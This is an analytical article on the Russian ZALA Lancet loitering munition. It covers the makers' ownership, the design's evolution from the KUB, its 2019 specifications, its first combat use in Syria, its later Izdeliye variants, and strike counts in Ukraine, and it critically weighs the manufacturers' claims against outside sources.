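# The ZALA Lancet loitering munition: design, variants and first combat use in Syria

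## The Lancet-1 and Lancet-3 as presented in 2019

The Lancet is a small Russian attack drone that destroys itself when it hits its target. ZALA Aero, based in Izhevsk, presented it in June 2019 in two sizes, the 5 kg Lancet-1 and the 12 kg Lancet-3. Russian forces first used it in combat in Syria and later in Ukraine, where it seriously hampered the 2023 counteroffensive, according to The Moscow Times (2024). Nearly all the performance figures published in 2019 came from ZALA or its partner, the rifle maker Kalashnikov, and the trade press mostly repeated them unchanged.

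The Lancet-1 and Lancet-3 are loitering munitions, unmanned aircraft with built-in warheads that can circle while an operator or software looks for a target, and that destroy themselves in the attack. *ZALA Lancet drone*, a summer 2019 article by ZALA Aero, gives a similar definition of "barrage munition", a literal translation of the Russian term, but adds that the drone detects its target independently. The definition doesn't need this addition by the manufacturer, because a munition that a person steers by camera until impact can also loiter.

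A loitering munition can wait over an area like a reusable armed drone, then fly into its target like a guided missile. A missile's crew normally fires it at something they have already found, and it has little time in the air to look for anything else. A reusable drone such as the Turkish Bayraktar can wait overhead for hours, but it releases its weapons and flies home. Because a loitering munition does not return, it can use its whole battery for the outward flight and the search, but every attack destroys the aircraft.

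ZALA argued in 2019 that such weapons shorten the time between sighting a target and striking it, since nobody has to wait for combat aircraft. It also argued that firing one costs much less than firing a precision shell, which needs a self-propelled gun and a crew. The comparison is a little unfair because it counts the gun and its crew but leaves out the drone's catapult and operators. ZALA gave no price for either weapon.

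### ZALA Aero and its owners

Alexander Zakharov, a local businessman, founded ZALA in the early 2000s and became its chief designer. The company sold unarmed drones for many years before it turned to munitions. *Who, How and Where Buys Components for the Deadliest Suicide Drones* (Romanovskiy, 2023), an investigation for the Russian outlet IStories, reports that ZALA advertised its drones for uses such as searching for missing people, firefighting and patrolling pipelines. It lists the interior and emergencies ministries, the Investigative Committee and state companies among the company's clients. Such contracts had brought CST, the group's main legal entity, 3.3 billion roubles since 2011. CST sold the military 5.3 billion roubles' worth of drones in 2022 and 2023 alone, so the arms business has overtaken the older one.

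Kalashnikov bought into ZALA in early 2015. Its chief executive at the time, Alexey Krivoruchko, announced at an arms fair that it would buy 51% of the company, according to Russian Aviation's *Kalashnikov Concern will launch production of motorboats and UAVs* (2015). Rostec, the Russian state corporation for defence and high technology, dates ZALA's membership of the Kalashnikov group to January of that year. Rostec also owned part of Kalashnikov, but a sale described in its *Interest of Private Investors in Kalashnikov's Capital Increased to 75%* (2018) left it with a blocking stake of 25% plus one share. When the Lancet appeared in 2019, private investors therefore owned most of ZALA's parent company, and the state kept a veto.

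Trade publications called ZALA a Kalashnikov subsidiary in 2019, and Novichkov's *Army 2021*, a report for the defence publisher Jane's, still did so two years later. The term no longer fits the known shareholdings. Romanovskiy found in June 2023 that Zakharov held 50.85% of CST and Kalashnikov the rest. *JOINT STOCK COMPANY CONCERN KALASHNIKOV*, an undated entry on the sanctions portal of Ukraine's military intelligence service (GUR), agrees, giving Kalashnikov's share as 49%. The United States treated Zakharov as the owner when it imposed sanctions on him, his family and his companies in November 2023, as Chronicle.lu reported. It is unclear how 51% became 49%; Kalashnikov may have sold a small part of its holding, or the two percentages may refer to different companies within the group.

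Since then the structure has changed again. *How Sanctions Loopholes Allow the Makers of the Italmas Drone*, published in June 2026 by the Ukrainian think tank StateWatch, identifies ZALA AERO JSC, a company set up in 2024. It is a holding company, with financial investments making up 22.66 billion of its 23.2 billion roubles in assets. The database OpenSanctions lists Zakharov as an owner, without a percentage. StateWatch still describes ZALA as part of Kalashnikov and, through it, of Rostec. Both descriptions can be loosely true, since a 49% partner has plenty of influence, but the evidence points to Zakharov controlling the main manufacturer. If Rostec's quarter of Kalashnikov and Kalashnikov's half of CST are both unchanged, Rostec's indirect share in CST is about an eighth.

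Kalashnikov now also has its own loitering munitions. The KUB, the drone that preceded the Lancet, was a ZALA design in 2019, but Kalra's *IDEX 2025* reports that Kalashnikov exhibited a new model of it as part of its own range. Rostec's *Kalashnikov Created Russia's First Tactical Guided Munition* (2026) credits Kalashnikov with developing another loitering munition.

### From the KUB to the Lancet

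Kalashnikov showed the KUB (also written KYB or KUB-BLA) in February 2019 at IDEX, the Abu Dhabi arms fair. It is a flying wing, an aircraft that is nearly all wing and has no separate tail. The makers pitched it to "smaller armies" as simple, effective and cheap, according to a Washington Post article that also ran in the South China Morning Post as *Kalashnikov, maker of the iconic AK-47, unveils cheap kamikaze drone*. Rostec said the drone could carry 3 kg to the target, fly at 80 to 130 km/h and stay in the air for up to 30 minutes. It measured 1,210 by 950 by 165 mm. The operator could direct it to a target by entering coordinates manually or by using an image from its guidance payload.

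Four months later ZALA had a drone that launched from the same catapult as the earlier one but looked nothing like it. The Lancet has a narrow body with two sets of four surfaces, one behind the other, each forming an X when seen from the front. Zakharov called this "double X" layout the company's own know-how and said it had never been used before on equipment of this type. The only support ZALA offered for that claim was its remark that Israeli loitering munitions usually have the layout of an ordinary aeroplane.

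Zakharov gave two reasons for the choice. The first was that the layout "behaves much better when diving and manoeuvring". ZALA's article explains that an ordinary aeroplane turns well about one axis and poorly about another, which matters when the target is moving. An aircraft with one flat wing has to roll before it can pull round to the side, whereas surfaces arranged in an X can push it up, down or sideways without a roll. Missiles have used the arrangement for decades for that reason, so the argument is sound regardless of the claim to have been first. The second reason was size. Because two sets of surfaces share the lift, each can be shorter than a single wing would have to be.

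ZALA said less about the design's drawback. Short, crossed surfaces generally produce more drag for the same lift than one long wing, which reduces the time a drone can loiter. The larger Lancet still had a longer stated endurance than the KUB, at 40 minutes against 30, but none of the 2019 material shows how much of the gain came from the airframe and how much from the battery.

ZALA's main argument for the electric motor was that no other type is as quiet. It also said that electric motors are more reliable, lighter and more compact than the alternative. The company put a picture of a green leaf on the body, as on its other electric drones, but explained that the environment was not the only consideration. Electric propulsion limits range, however. The Italmas, a loitering munition that ZALA unveiled in 2023, has an internal combustion engine, and the company advertises a range of more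 than 200 km for it.

The other large change was the video link. ZALA wrote that the Lancet, unlike the KUB, has a television channel for guidance and keeps the operator in visual contact until it touches the target. The news site Army Recognition reported from the exhibition that Vladimir Dmitriyev, then Kalashnikov's director general, said the operator could control the munition even in the last stage of flight. The video also let the operator see whether the attack had succeeded. If a munition flies to set coordinates without a video link, the operator can't steer it at the end or see the result, and the munition is wasted if the target has driven off. ZALA also claimed that the Lancet could find targets on its own and needed no satellite navigation.

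The published figures don't support some of the improvements advertised over the KUB. Army Recognition described the Lancet as having a heavier payload, but Rostec had given the KUB's payload as 3 kg, the same as the Lancet-3's and three times the Lancet-1's. The KUB was also faster, at 130 km/h to the Lancet's 110. ZALA wrote that it had reduced the weight to "only 12kg" but didn't give the KUB's weight. Army Recognition's suggestion that the Lancet seemed to be the first known Russian loitering munition also seems inconsistent with its own mention of the KUB, which ZALA clearly regarded as the earlier one. The Lancet's advantages were a camera link, a layout better suited to chasing moving targets and, for the larger version, ten more minutes in the air.

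### The presentation at Army-2019

The Army-2019 defence exhibition ran from 25 to 30 June at Kubinka, near Moscow (Vranic, 2019). Kalashnikov announced the Lancet on the opening day. Its statement, carried in Russian Aviation's *Kalashnikov presented precision UAV weapon system ZALA LANCET* (2019), described one weapon with a take-off weight of up to 12 kg and a range of 40 km, and did not mention a smaller one.

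ZALA's own article says that it presented two versions, with the same airframe and some shared internal systems. Jane's saw one. Its report, which a blog reproduced as Asymmetric Dialogue's *Kalashnikov shows 'kamikaze' UAS for first time*, states that only the Lancet-3 was on display and that Kalashnikov told the magazine about the second configuration. The two accounts are easy to reconcile if "presented" means announced. The Lancet-1 was then, as far as the public could tell, a set of numbers. (Jane's also translated the name as "Lance". ZALA's headline encouraged this by calling the drone a spear, but the text explains that the name refers to its shape and to surgical precision, so the surgeon's blade is the better reading.)

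The Lancet figures below come from Kalashnikov and ZALA, as reported by Army Recognition and Jane's, and the KUB figures come from Rostec's announcement.

| | KUB | Lancet-1 | Lancet-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-off weight | no figure | 5 kg | 12 kg |
| Payload | 3 kg | 1 kg | 3 kg |
| Endurance | 30 min | 30 min | 40 min |
| Speed | 80–130 km/h | 80–110 km/h | 80–110 km/h |
| Range | no figure | no separate figure | 40 km |

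The sources agree on the figures, but this is weak confirmation because they all got them from the same people. The range is the least certain figure. Kalashnikov's statement gave 40 km for a 12 kg drone, which was certainly the Lancet-3. Later tables often list 40 km for the Lancet-1 as well, but the 2019 announcements gave no separate range for it. Payload makes up a quarter of the Lancet-3's weight and a fifth of the Lancet-1's. Three Lancet-1s would weigh 15 kg and carry the same 3 kg payload as one Lancet-3, but they could hit three separate targets.

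Accounts from 2019 differ on how much testing the Lancet had completed by June. Kalashnikov said on 25 June that testing was complete, while Army Recognition reported completed trials only for the Lancet-3. In July, Zakharov told the state news agency TASS that factory trials were complete, according to Air Recognition (2019). In Russian practice, the manufacturer runs factory trials to satisfy itself that the product works, and the defence ministry then holds state trials before accepting a weapon for service. Zakharov's account is probably the most reliable because it is more specific and comes from the designer. It indicates that ZALA had finished its own tests, and the 2019 announcements do not claim that the ministry had finished any.

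The KUB offers a precedent. Rostec described it in February 2019 as successfully tested and ready for use, but it reportedly passed its state trials only around the end of 2021. The word "tested" in an exhibition announcement therefore seems to have referred to the seller's own tests.

### Range against time to search

A reader who sees 40 km and 40 minutes side by side might suppose that the Lancet-3 can fly 40 km and then circle for 40 minutes. It can't. Range here means the distance at which the munition can attack a target, endurance covers the entire flight, and the journey out uses up part of it. The time left for searching is

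time to search = endurance − distance ÷ speed.

At 110 km/h, a Lancet-3 takes about 22 minutes to reach a target 40 km away, which leaves about 18 of its 40 minutes of flight time to search the area. At 80 km/h, the trip takes 30 minutes and leaves 10. The Lancet-1 can fly for only 30 minutes, so it has about 8 minutes to search at the higher speed and none at the lower.

| Distance to target area | Lancet-1, at 80 and 110 km/h | Lancet-3, at 80 and 110 km/h |
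|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 22 and 25 min | 32 and 35 min |
| 20 km | 15 and 19 min | 25 and 29 min |
| 30 km | 7 and 14 min | 17 and 24 min |
| 40 km | 0 and 8 min | 10 and 18 min |

An operator who wants a Lancet-3 to spend 20 minutes over the target area can send it no farther than about 27 km at 80 km/h, or about 37 km at 110 km/h.

The larger number in each pair is probably too high. It is correct only if the drone can stay up for its full endurance at top speed, and electric aircraft normally drain their batteries faster at higher speeds. Manufacturers tend to quote endurance at an economical speed. If Kalashnikov did that, the 10 minutes for a Lancet-3 at 40 km is closer to the truth than the 18. A headwind would reduce the time further. Flying at 80 km/h into a 20 km/h headwind, the drone covers the ground at 60 km/h and uses its full 40 minutes of endurance to go 40 km.

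Even so, the advertised 40 km range is shorter than the battery would allow. In 40 minutes, the drone could fly about 53 km in still air at 80 km/h, or 73 km at 110 km/h. Kalashnikov gave no reason for the lower figure, but may have chosen it to leave a margin for searching or because the video link reached no further. The one-way design greatly extends the drone's reach, since one with the same battery that had to return could fly out only about 27 km at 80 km/h and would have no time to search.

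The Lancet-1 has less time to loiter. If the 40 km range applies to it at all, it can barely loiter at that distance, and its operator would need to know the target's location before launch, much as with a missile. It can loiter properly only at shorter distances, such as 10 or 20 km, where it has a quarter of an hour or more to search.

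## Combat testing in Syria

The Lancet's first combat use is usually dated to November 2020, in the Syrian civil war, about seventeen months after ZALA presented the drone near Moscow. Russia had fought on the Syrian government's side since 2015, and by 2020 the rebels' main stronghold was the north-western province of Idlib.

The Russian statements behind that date are less precise. At the end of 2020, Sergei Chemezov, the head of Rostec, called the Lancet highly effective after tests in Syria, according to South Africa Today's *'Flying AK-47'*, a reprint of a 2021 article by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Chatham House, the London think tank, dates Rostec's official announcement to February 2021 and says it also covered the KUB. Both dates can be right if Chemezov spoke first and Rostec confirmed his statement later.

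The only figure for Lancet strikes in Syria came from an unnamed Russian arms industry source, who spoke to the state news agency RIA Novosti in 2021. According to The EurAsian Times, the source said Russian forces in Syria had received an experimental batch of Lancets the year before and had already made "several dozen high-precision strikes" with them. The batch must have been at least that large. The source did not say how many Lancets the crews launched or how many missed, so no one can calculate a hit rate.

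Some accounts put the start of testing earlier. Sébastien Roblin's *Drones Hunting Drones* (The National Interest, 2021) dates the testing of Russian loitering munitions in Syria to 2019 and 2020, and Army Recognition wrote in April 2021 that Russian commandos had used them there for several years. Much of the disagreement probably comes from treating the KUB and the Lancet as one weapon. Roblin reports that Russian forces tried out the KUB in Syria in 2019 and found its electronics and control station inadequate, particularly the lack of a video link. If so, the 2019 date refers to the KUB and the 2020 date to the Lancet.

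### The broadcast of April 2021

On 18 April 2021 the state television channel Rossiya 1 showed Lancets attacking two targets in Idlib. It said both belonged to Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), the Islamist group that grew out of the al-Nusra Front. The Jamestown Foundation's *Russian UAV Technology and Loitering Munitions* attributes the footage to the Defence Ministry and the strikes to Russia's Special Operations Forces. The Russian side chose to show these two attacks out of several dozen.

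In the first film, a Lancet leaves its catapult and later dives at a pickup truck. Rossiya 1 said that HTS commanders were using the truck and that the munition destroyed it. Part of the film comes from the Lancet's own camera, whose picture cuts out at the explosion. Another drone filmed the attack from above. According to Roblin, that recording shows the Lancet hitting the ground in front of the truck, "seemingly a near miss", and exploding with a bright flash. An explosion that close could still have disabled an unarmoured pickup or killed people in it. The film doesn't show whether it did, or whether the passengers were commanders.

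The other film shows a man at a machine gun who runs into a nearby shack. Seconds later a drone explodes beside it. Rossiya 1 presented this as the destruction of a machine-gun position, although the gunner had already left the gun. The overhead footage does not show whether the operator saw him run and followed him, which would be a good demonstration of steering by video in the last seconds of flight, or was aiming at the shack all along.

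ZALA had advertised the Lancet as able to find targets on its own and confirm hits with its video. In Army Recognition's account of the attack on the pickup, however, the accompanying drone found the truck. That drone also provided better evidence of the result, because the Lancet's camera stopped working on impact. The film therefore supports the claim that an operator could watch the Lancet's dive through its camera, but not the claim that the Lancet could find targets on its own.

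### Other claims made on air

Rossiya 1 also reported that the KUB had taken part in an attack in Idlib in October 2015. Army Recognition found this dubious, since the makers presented the KUB only in 2019. However, an army can use a prototype years before anyone exhibits it. There were also reports of such attacks at the time. MEMRI's *Syrian Opposition* (2015) relays an opposition website's account of six small remote-controlled drones that exploded on 19 October 2015 beside positions of the rebel group Ahrar al-Sham in Idlib, killing and wounding several fighters.

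The same reports, however, suggest that the drones were not KUBs. The opposition outlets disagreed about who had sent them, and according to MEMRI's summary, one outlet blamed militias equipped with Iranian-made drones and portable launchers. Iran had displayed suicide drones in an exercise the year before. Russia's intervention was only weeks old, and the KUB did not pass its state trials until six years later. Russia could have used a prototype in Idlib in October 2015, but only the broadcaster's claim connects the KUB with those explosions.

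Zakharov told the channel that crews had launched several Lancets from a boat and that all of them had worked with "100 percent effectiveness". Army Recognition said it was probably a Raptor-class patrol boat. Zakharov didn't say how many launches there were, what the targets were or whether "worked" meant hitting them. A perfect record over a handful of launches is weak evidence of reliability. If "several" meant five, a munition that failed one time in five would still have a perfect run about a third of the time. Zakharov also didn't say that these launches took place in Syria, so they belong with the maker's own tests.

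The claim that drew the most attention abroad was "air mining", in which Lancets would wait in the sky and ram hostile drones that came near. Hambling (2021), in *Russia Plans 'Flying Minefield' To Counter Drone Attacks*, links the idea to the recent trouble Russian air defences had had with enemy drones, and ZALA's promotional video shows a Lancet striking what looks like a Turkish Bayraktar. Zakharov said that a Lancet could mine the air "for several hours". The EurAsian Times reported a bolder claim, that each munition would patrol an area 20 miles square for "tens of hours".

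The Lancet-3 can fly for 40 minutes, so keeping one in the air would take five launches for three hours and 36 for a full day, even if each munition spent its whole flight on patrol. The EurAsian Times suggested that operators could launch them in turns, as the US Air Force does with its Reaper drones. But a Reaper can be refuelled and flown again, while every Lancet launched would be lost whether or not an enemy appeared.

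The Lancet is also slower in level flight than the enemy drones it is meant to intercept. Zakharov gave their speed as about 150 km/h, while the Lancet's advertised maximum is 110 km/h. An intruder could cross a 20-mile (32 km) box in about 13 minutes, while a Lancet would need nearly 18. Zakharov argued that the Lancet could make up the difference by diving at 300 km/h, but it would have to start above its target. Roblin points out that a Bayraktar can fly at 18,000 to 27,000 feet, quite possibly higher than a Lancet-3 can climb.

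The air mining advertised for the Lancet in 2021 was still a concept, some way from a working capability. According to Army Recognition, ZALA had so far tested the idea against balloons and gave no date for a finished system. A year later, the military commentator Nikolai Poroskov still described air mining as something the Lancet could provide, in Army Recognition's *Russia armed forces have tested in Syria serial production of kamikaze drones*.

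Zakharov also said that Russia had not fallen behind Israel in this field and that Israelis had begun copying Russian ideas. Army Recognition, whose article came from TASS, called this "extremely disputable". It noted that the Israeli company UVision had created its Hero family of munitions long before the Lancet, which the Hero-120 resembles. This also counts against Zakharov's 2019 claim that the Lancet was the first such weapon with a double-X layout.

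### Evidence from the ground

People in north-western Syria did report suicide drones in these years. The difficulty is to connect any of them with the Lancet.

The best-documented case comes from 31 October 2020, a day before combat testing is usually said to have begun. Overt Defense's *New Suicide Drone Seen Again in Syria* (2020) reports that a drone attacked a howitzer at Nahla, in Idlib, the second such attack that year. The gun belonged to the National Liberation Front, a coalition of rebel groups backed by Turkey, and the video was too poor to show whether the drone had damaged it. Overt Defense called the drone new and not yet officially announced. The Lancet had been shown at Kubinka sixteen months earlier, so this description is odd unless it referred to the deployment.

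Local witnesses gave a different account of that day. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, collected reports that suicide drones had attacked people harvesting olives around the same village, which it spells Nahlia. One exploded near a civilian car and injured three people, including an elderly woman with a head wound. Airwars lists both the Russian and the Iranian military as suspects and grades the case "contested". On the same morning, another drone reportedly killed one civilian and injured five on farmland at Taltuna, farther north. Airwars records allegations against Russian, Syrian and Iranian forces in that case.

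Both the target and the attacker at Nahla therefore remain uncertain. Several drones may have attacked more than one target, since a rebel gun and an olive grove can easily be close together. One side may also have misreported what the drones hit.

Another possible Lancet strike took place on 11 February 2021 in northern Latakia, the province west of Idlib. The EurAsian Times reported that a Russian loitering munition had set fire to a pickup carrying ammunition for the Turkistan Islamic Party, a mostly Uyghur jihadist group. Russia did not confirm the strike. Video of a burning vehicle is not enough to identify the weapon that hit it.

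The casualty totals are also hard to use. In a report on the KUB's trials, The New Arab quotes a count by the Syrian Civil Defence, the volunteer rescuers known as the White Helmets, of three drone attacks since the start of the year, with at least three dead and six injured. One of the cases it describes, olive pickers hurt at Nahlia on 31 October, matches Airwars' entry for 2020 in nearly every detail, so the count may mix two years. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Russian ‘Suicide Drone’ Kills HTS Militants in Idlib* quotes another White Helmets official, who spoke of five civilians killed and more than 20 wounded in three villages during the 2020 olive harvest, but the article describes a drone that hung from a parachute and carried about 200 grams of explosive. The Lancet has no parachute, and even the smaller version carries five times as much explosive.

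No independently identified Lancet wreckage from Syria has come to light, nor has any casualty record that mentions the weapon by name. Local records did sometimes distinguish between weapons. *Like a thunderbolt*, a report on laser-guided weapons in Syria, attributes 70 deaths and 102 injuries in 2021 to Krasnopol, a Russian guided artillery shell. Lancet strikes may have been too few to stand out, or may have hit mostly fighters, whose losses armed groups tend to hide. They may also have been recorded as "suicide drone" or "airstrike".

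Later writers have added to the confusion about whom the Lancet was used against. Faragasso, in *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts*, writes that Russia tested it against "Turkish forces", but the headline of the cited article has "Turkish militants", which more likely means rebels backed by Turkey.

### What "combat tested" means here

Russian forces probably used Lancets in Syria. The films show the drone at work, officials and the designer agree that it was used there, and nobody had much reason to invent a deployment that the Defence Ministry could deny. Crews would have learned to launch the munition in the field and to work with a reconnaissance drone. According to the Sputnik article, the experience helped the designers finish their prototypes.

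The Lancet's effectiveness in Syria is harder to judge, because only its makers and the Russian state have reported results, and they have reported only successes. Samuel Bendett, an American specialist in Russian drones, told The Kyiv Independent that Russia found in Syria that such munitions "can actually be quite effective". The Lancet's later record in Ukraine makes that plausible but doesn't show how well the experimental batch performed. Trials in Syria could also go badly. Chatham House describes how the Uran-9, a Russian armed ground robot, repeatedly failed to communicate, move and fire properly there, though the army still acquired it.

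The rebels were also fairly weak opponents. A pickup and a machine gun are soft targets, and the rebels had little to stop a small drone compared with a regular army. Success against them was evidence that the Lancet could reach and strike a target in the field, but much weaker evidence of how it would perform against armour, air defences or heavy jamming.

### Requirements, trials and a redesign

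In August 2021, after the strikes in Syria, the Defence Ministry agreed technical requirements for the Lancet. Air Recognition's *Russian Defense Ministry agrees requirements to Lancet combat drone* (2021) attributes the news to the Kalashnikov Group. According to VOI's *Successfully Carrying Out Mission In Syria, Kamikaze 'Flying Kalashnikov' Drone ZALA Lancet*, the company made the statement on 25 August, and testing was to follow by the end of the year. The reprinted Sputnik article calls the tests state trials.

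The customer settled what the weapon had to do only after it had been used in combat. The Lancets in Syria were therefore prototypes, although Kalashnikov had said in 2019 that testing was complete.

It is unknown whether the state trials took place in 2021. Nobody appears to have announced a result for the Lancet, although Army Recognition reported that ZALA's press office had publicised the KUB's success. *Russia actively engages ZALA Aero drones* (Air Recognition, 2022) dated that success to November 2021. Poroskov wrote in April 2022 that both drones had finished trials in June 2019, but those can only have been the maker's own. He also wrongly gave the Lancet-3 a piston engine, so his details need some caution. He reported that batch production of Russian loitering munitions had begun by April 2022. The ministry may have tested the Lancet without publicity, or the invasion of Ukraine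 in February 2022 may have begun before the trials were finished.

In mid-February 2022 RIA Novosti reported an upgraded Lancet-3 in Syria, according to *Syria functions as combat lab for redesigned Lancet-3 loitering munition*, an article in the trade publication Shephard. Israeli sources then told Shephard that they had noticed a larger warhead. The sources are anonymous and Shephard does not give the warhead's weight, but their account is the closest thing to confirmation of the Syrian testing from outside Russia. The 3 kg payload advertised in 2019 was therefore probably out of date before the Lancet's first known strikes in Ukraine in July 2022.

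## What Izdeliye 51, 52 and 53 are, and how payload and range changed

ZALA announced the Lancet-1 and Lancet-3 in 2019, but its exhibition publicity from 2025 and 2026 uses neither name. The company now offers the Izdeliye 51 and Izdeliye 52, and in 2023 it showed an Izdeliye 53. Izdeliye is Russian for "product" or "item", and the number is a factory designation. The numbers in the 2019 names matched the payload in kilograms, but the factory numbers don't correspond to any characteristic of the drones, apparently not even the order in which they appeared. Writers have matched them to the older names in several incompatible ways.

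### Conflicting accounts of 51 and 52

Army Recognition's *Russia triple production of updated ZALA Lancet kamikaze drones and launchers* (July 2023) describes the Izdeliye 52 as the original, with a 3 kg warhead, and the Izdeliye 51 as an upgrade with a warhead of more than 5 kg and an endurance of one hour. Army Technology also calls the 51 the successor of the 52. Sputnik's *Product-53* (2023), however, equates the 51 with the 12 kg Lancet-3 and the 52 with the 5 kg Lancet-1. According to armsnet's *Zala Lancet-3M*, a copy of an entry from the weapons database Deagel, the 52 is instead an improved Lancet-3 unveiled in December 2022.

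ZALA's *Evolution of the Lancet-E RUK capabilities at UMEX 2026* shows the Izdeliye 51E and 52E (E for export), both with the double-X layout, and calls the 51E the most powerful munition of the series. Mandal's *DSA 2026*, a Jane's report that quotes a representative of the state arms exporter Rosoboronexport, gives payloads of 5 kg for the latest 51E and 3 kg for the latest 52E. Army Recognition's *Russia presents ZALA Z-51E kamikaze drone to Malaysia for rapid strikes*, from April 2026, describes the 51 as the larger aircraft and the 52 as smaller, with symmetrical X-wings.

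On these figures, the 52 can't be a renamed Lancet-1. Its 3 kg payload would make up 60% of a 5 kg drone, while the 2019 models carried a fifth to a quarter of their weight. The 51 isn't just a renamed Lancet-3 either, since it carries 5 kg instead of 3 and weighs up to 18 kg instead of 12. Sputnik was right that the 51 is larger than the 52, but it seems to have assumed that the two sizes in use in 2023 were the same as the 2019 models.

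The evidence best supports identifying the 52 as the Lancet-3 or a close descendant, and the 51 as a larger drone that followed. Army Recognition's 2023 account therefore has the payloads right and probably the order too. Calling the 51 an "upgrade" is misleading only if it suggests that the 51 replaced the 52. ZALA modernised both in 2025, according to www1.ru's *New Generation of Lancet Loitering Munitions Developed in Russia* (2025), and still offers both.

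The Izdeliye 51's introduction date is less certain. Ukrainska Pravda's *A scalpel against air defences* (2026) says Russia introduced it in 2023 and calls it the main model today, but also uses "Izdeliye-51" for the drone unveiled in 2019. ZALA was advertising a simulator for the "Izdeliye-52/51" in November 2022, so the designation is older than 2023, even if the drone didn't reach the front in numbers until that year.

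The armsnet entry for the "Lancet-3M" gives "Product 52E" as another name for it, but describes a larger drone with a modified airframe and a range of 70 km, which fits Izdeliye 51 better. The entry probably combines the two variants, so the name "Lancet-3M" is not useful here.

### What became of the Lancet-1

ZALA appears to have dropped the Lancet-1 without announcing it. The smallest munition in the current export range carries three times the Lancet-1's payload, and Army Technology writes that the Lancet-3 became the preferred choice. There is no known combat use of the Lancet-1.

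One likely reason is competition from much cheaper drones. Kyiv Independent's *How Russia’s homegrown Lancet drone became so feared in Ukraine* (2023) compares the Lancet-1's payload to that of the larger FPV drones, quadcopters that a pilot flies through an on-board camera. These usually reach about 7 km. The Lancet-1 could fly much farther, but its short endurance meant that delivering 1 kg of payload justified a catapult and a dedicated crew only over a fairly narrow range of distances.

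### Izdeliye 53

The Izdeliye 53 is a different aircraft, with four wings near the front that unfold after launch and no second set behind them. Sputnik describes the wings as mounted "at 45 degree angles, rather than in an X configuration", which makes sense only if the 45 degrees refers to how far they sweep back, because they still form an X when seen from the front. The Kyiv Independent calls the layout a single "pinwheel" X. Sputnik attributes the aircraft's development to Aeroscan, a ZALA affiliate. Russian television showed it in July 2023, in a report from a ZALA factory in a former shopping centre in Izhevsk, and it appeared at the Army-2023 exhibition in August.

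The drone's folding wings let it fit in a sealed tube used for both transport and launch. A crew can carry single tubes or mount them on a light vehicle in two-by-two blocks, which explains why Army Recognition describes a launcher for up to four. Sputnik gives a payload of up to 5 kg. ZALA advertised the 53 as able to fly in groups and choose targets by itself, but there is little evidence that it has flown in combat.

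Zakharov said in July 2023 that battlefield tests had already taken place. The television report showed folded drones in their tubes and one blurry launch, and used animation for the flight. On 21 October 2023 Russian Telegram channels published film of what they called the first combat use, an attack on a Czech-made Vampire rocket launcher. The film came from the munition's nose camera, which can't show what kind of wings it had, so it could be another model. The Kyiv Independent found no independent verification, and a spokesman for Ukrainian military intelligence said there was no evidence of mass use. ZALA has left the 53 out of its export system. The drone exists, but its claimed combat record is based on the film and ZALA's word.

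The table gives the latest export figures for the 51 and 52, which come from ZALA, Rosoboronexport and Army Recognition, and the 2023 descriptions of the 53.

| | Izdeliye 51 | Izdeliye 52 | Izdeliye 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airframe | two X-shaped sets, the rear one smaller | two X-shaped sets of equal size | one X of folding wings |
| Take-off weight | up to 18 kg | no figure | no figure |
| Payload | 5 kg | 3 kg | up to 5 kg |
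| Endurance | 50 min | 30 min | no figure |
| Range | 45 km | 35 km | no figure |
| Launch | catapult or single-use launcher | catapult | tube |

For the 52's missing weight, the Lancet-3's 12 kg is a reasonable guess.

### Why the payload grew

If the larger warhead reported from Syria in early 2022 was real, ZALA had begun increasing the payload before Lancets appeared in Ukraine. The war in Ukraine then gave it a much stronger reason to continue than the soft targets in Idlib had. Army Recognition estimates that about half of Lancet attacks in Ukraine have targeted artillery, 20 to 25% armoured vehicles, and 10 to 15% air defences and radars. It considers the small warhead the main limit on the weapon's effect and writes that crews often need several Lancets for one target.

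Ukrainian crews made the problem worse by putting nets around their guns. According to the Kyiv Independent, a warhead that goes off against a net is unlikely to do much damage compared with a direct hit. Ukrainska Pravda reports that at least 15 variants weighing up to 5 kg have replaced the original 3 kg warhead.

ZALA obtained the larger payload mostly by building a larger aircraft. Take-off weight rose by half, from 12 to as much as 18 kg, while payload rose by two thirds, which increased its share of the total from 25% to about 28%. Army Recognition's own figures therefore don't support its statement that the design favours range and endurance by "reducing the proportion of mass allocated to payload".

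The price doesn't seem to have risen in step with payload and range. Army Recognition put it at about 3 million roubles ($35,000) in 2023 and at $35,000 to $40,000 in 2026. Both are outside estimates, and the later one may be partly based on the earlier one.

### Counting strikes in Ukraine

LostArmour, a Russian website that catalogues published strike videos, keeps the best-known record of Lancet results. By 28 February 2024 it had listed 1,163 strikes since July 2022, with 363 targets (31%) recorded as destroyed and 615 (53%) as damaged. The Lancet failed to hit in 92 cases, and the result was unclear in 91.

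These percentages are based only on published videos. Crews have little reason to release footage of a miss, and a Lancet lost on the way may leave no useful footage. If there were one unpublished failure for every published strike, the share of launches that destroyed a target would fall from 31% to 16%. Nobody outside the Russian forces knows the real ratio. The site's contributors also had to judge from a few seconds of video whether a vehicle was beyond repair.

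An earlier LostArmour total allows a rough test of the larger warhead. By 3 October 2023 the site had listed 667 strikes, with 210 targets destroyed. The next 496 strikes therefore destroyed 153, or 31%, the same share as before. If the 5 kg version was becoming more common in those months, it did not visibly raise that share. The extra weight may still have helped, since the Ukrainians were protecting their equipment better at the same time and the totals don't separate the 51 from the 52.

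Later counts are larger and less careful. Novichkov's *ADEX 2024* cites open data for more than 2,300 ground targets destroyed by September 2024, all on video. His *Dubai Airshow 2025* repeats ZALA's claim of more than 4,000 targets destroyed by November 2025, including over 500 tanks and more than 260 American M777 howitzers. But Ukrainska Pravda reported in April 2026 that Russian open-source groups claim about 4,000 *strikes*. ZALA has probably counted every filmed strike as a destroyed target. At LostArmour's earlier rate, 4,000 strikes would mean about 1,250 targets destroyed and 2,100 damaged. A howitzer repaired and hit again would be counted twice.

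If all these totals count strikes, the pace rose from about 58 a month up to February 2024 to roughly 160 a month from then until September 2024, then fell to about 120 a month over the following fourteen months. The rise fits with ZALA's claim in July 2023 that it had tripled production. Interceptor drones are a plausible cause of the later decline. Ukrainska Pravda reports that, according to Brave1, a Ukrainian defence-technology organisation, they are bringing down more Lancets and more of the reconnaissance drones that find targets for them.

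### How far a Lancet can reach

In September 2023 Russian sources published film of a Lancet hitting a MiG-29 fighter parked at Dovhyntseve airbase, near Kryvyi Rih. A Su-25 attack aircraft was hit there a few weeks later. The Kyiv Independent puts the base about 65 km from the nearest Russian-held territory, and other accounts give 70 km. Both distances are far beyond the 40 km range that Kalashnikov advertised in 2019.

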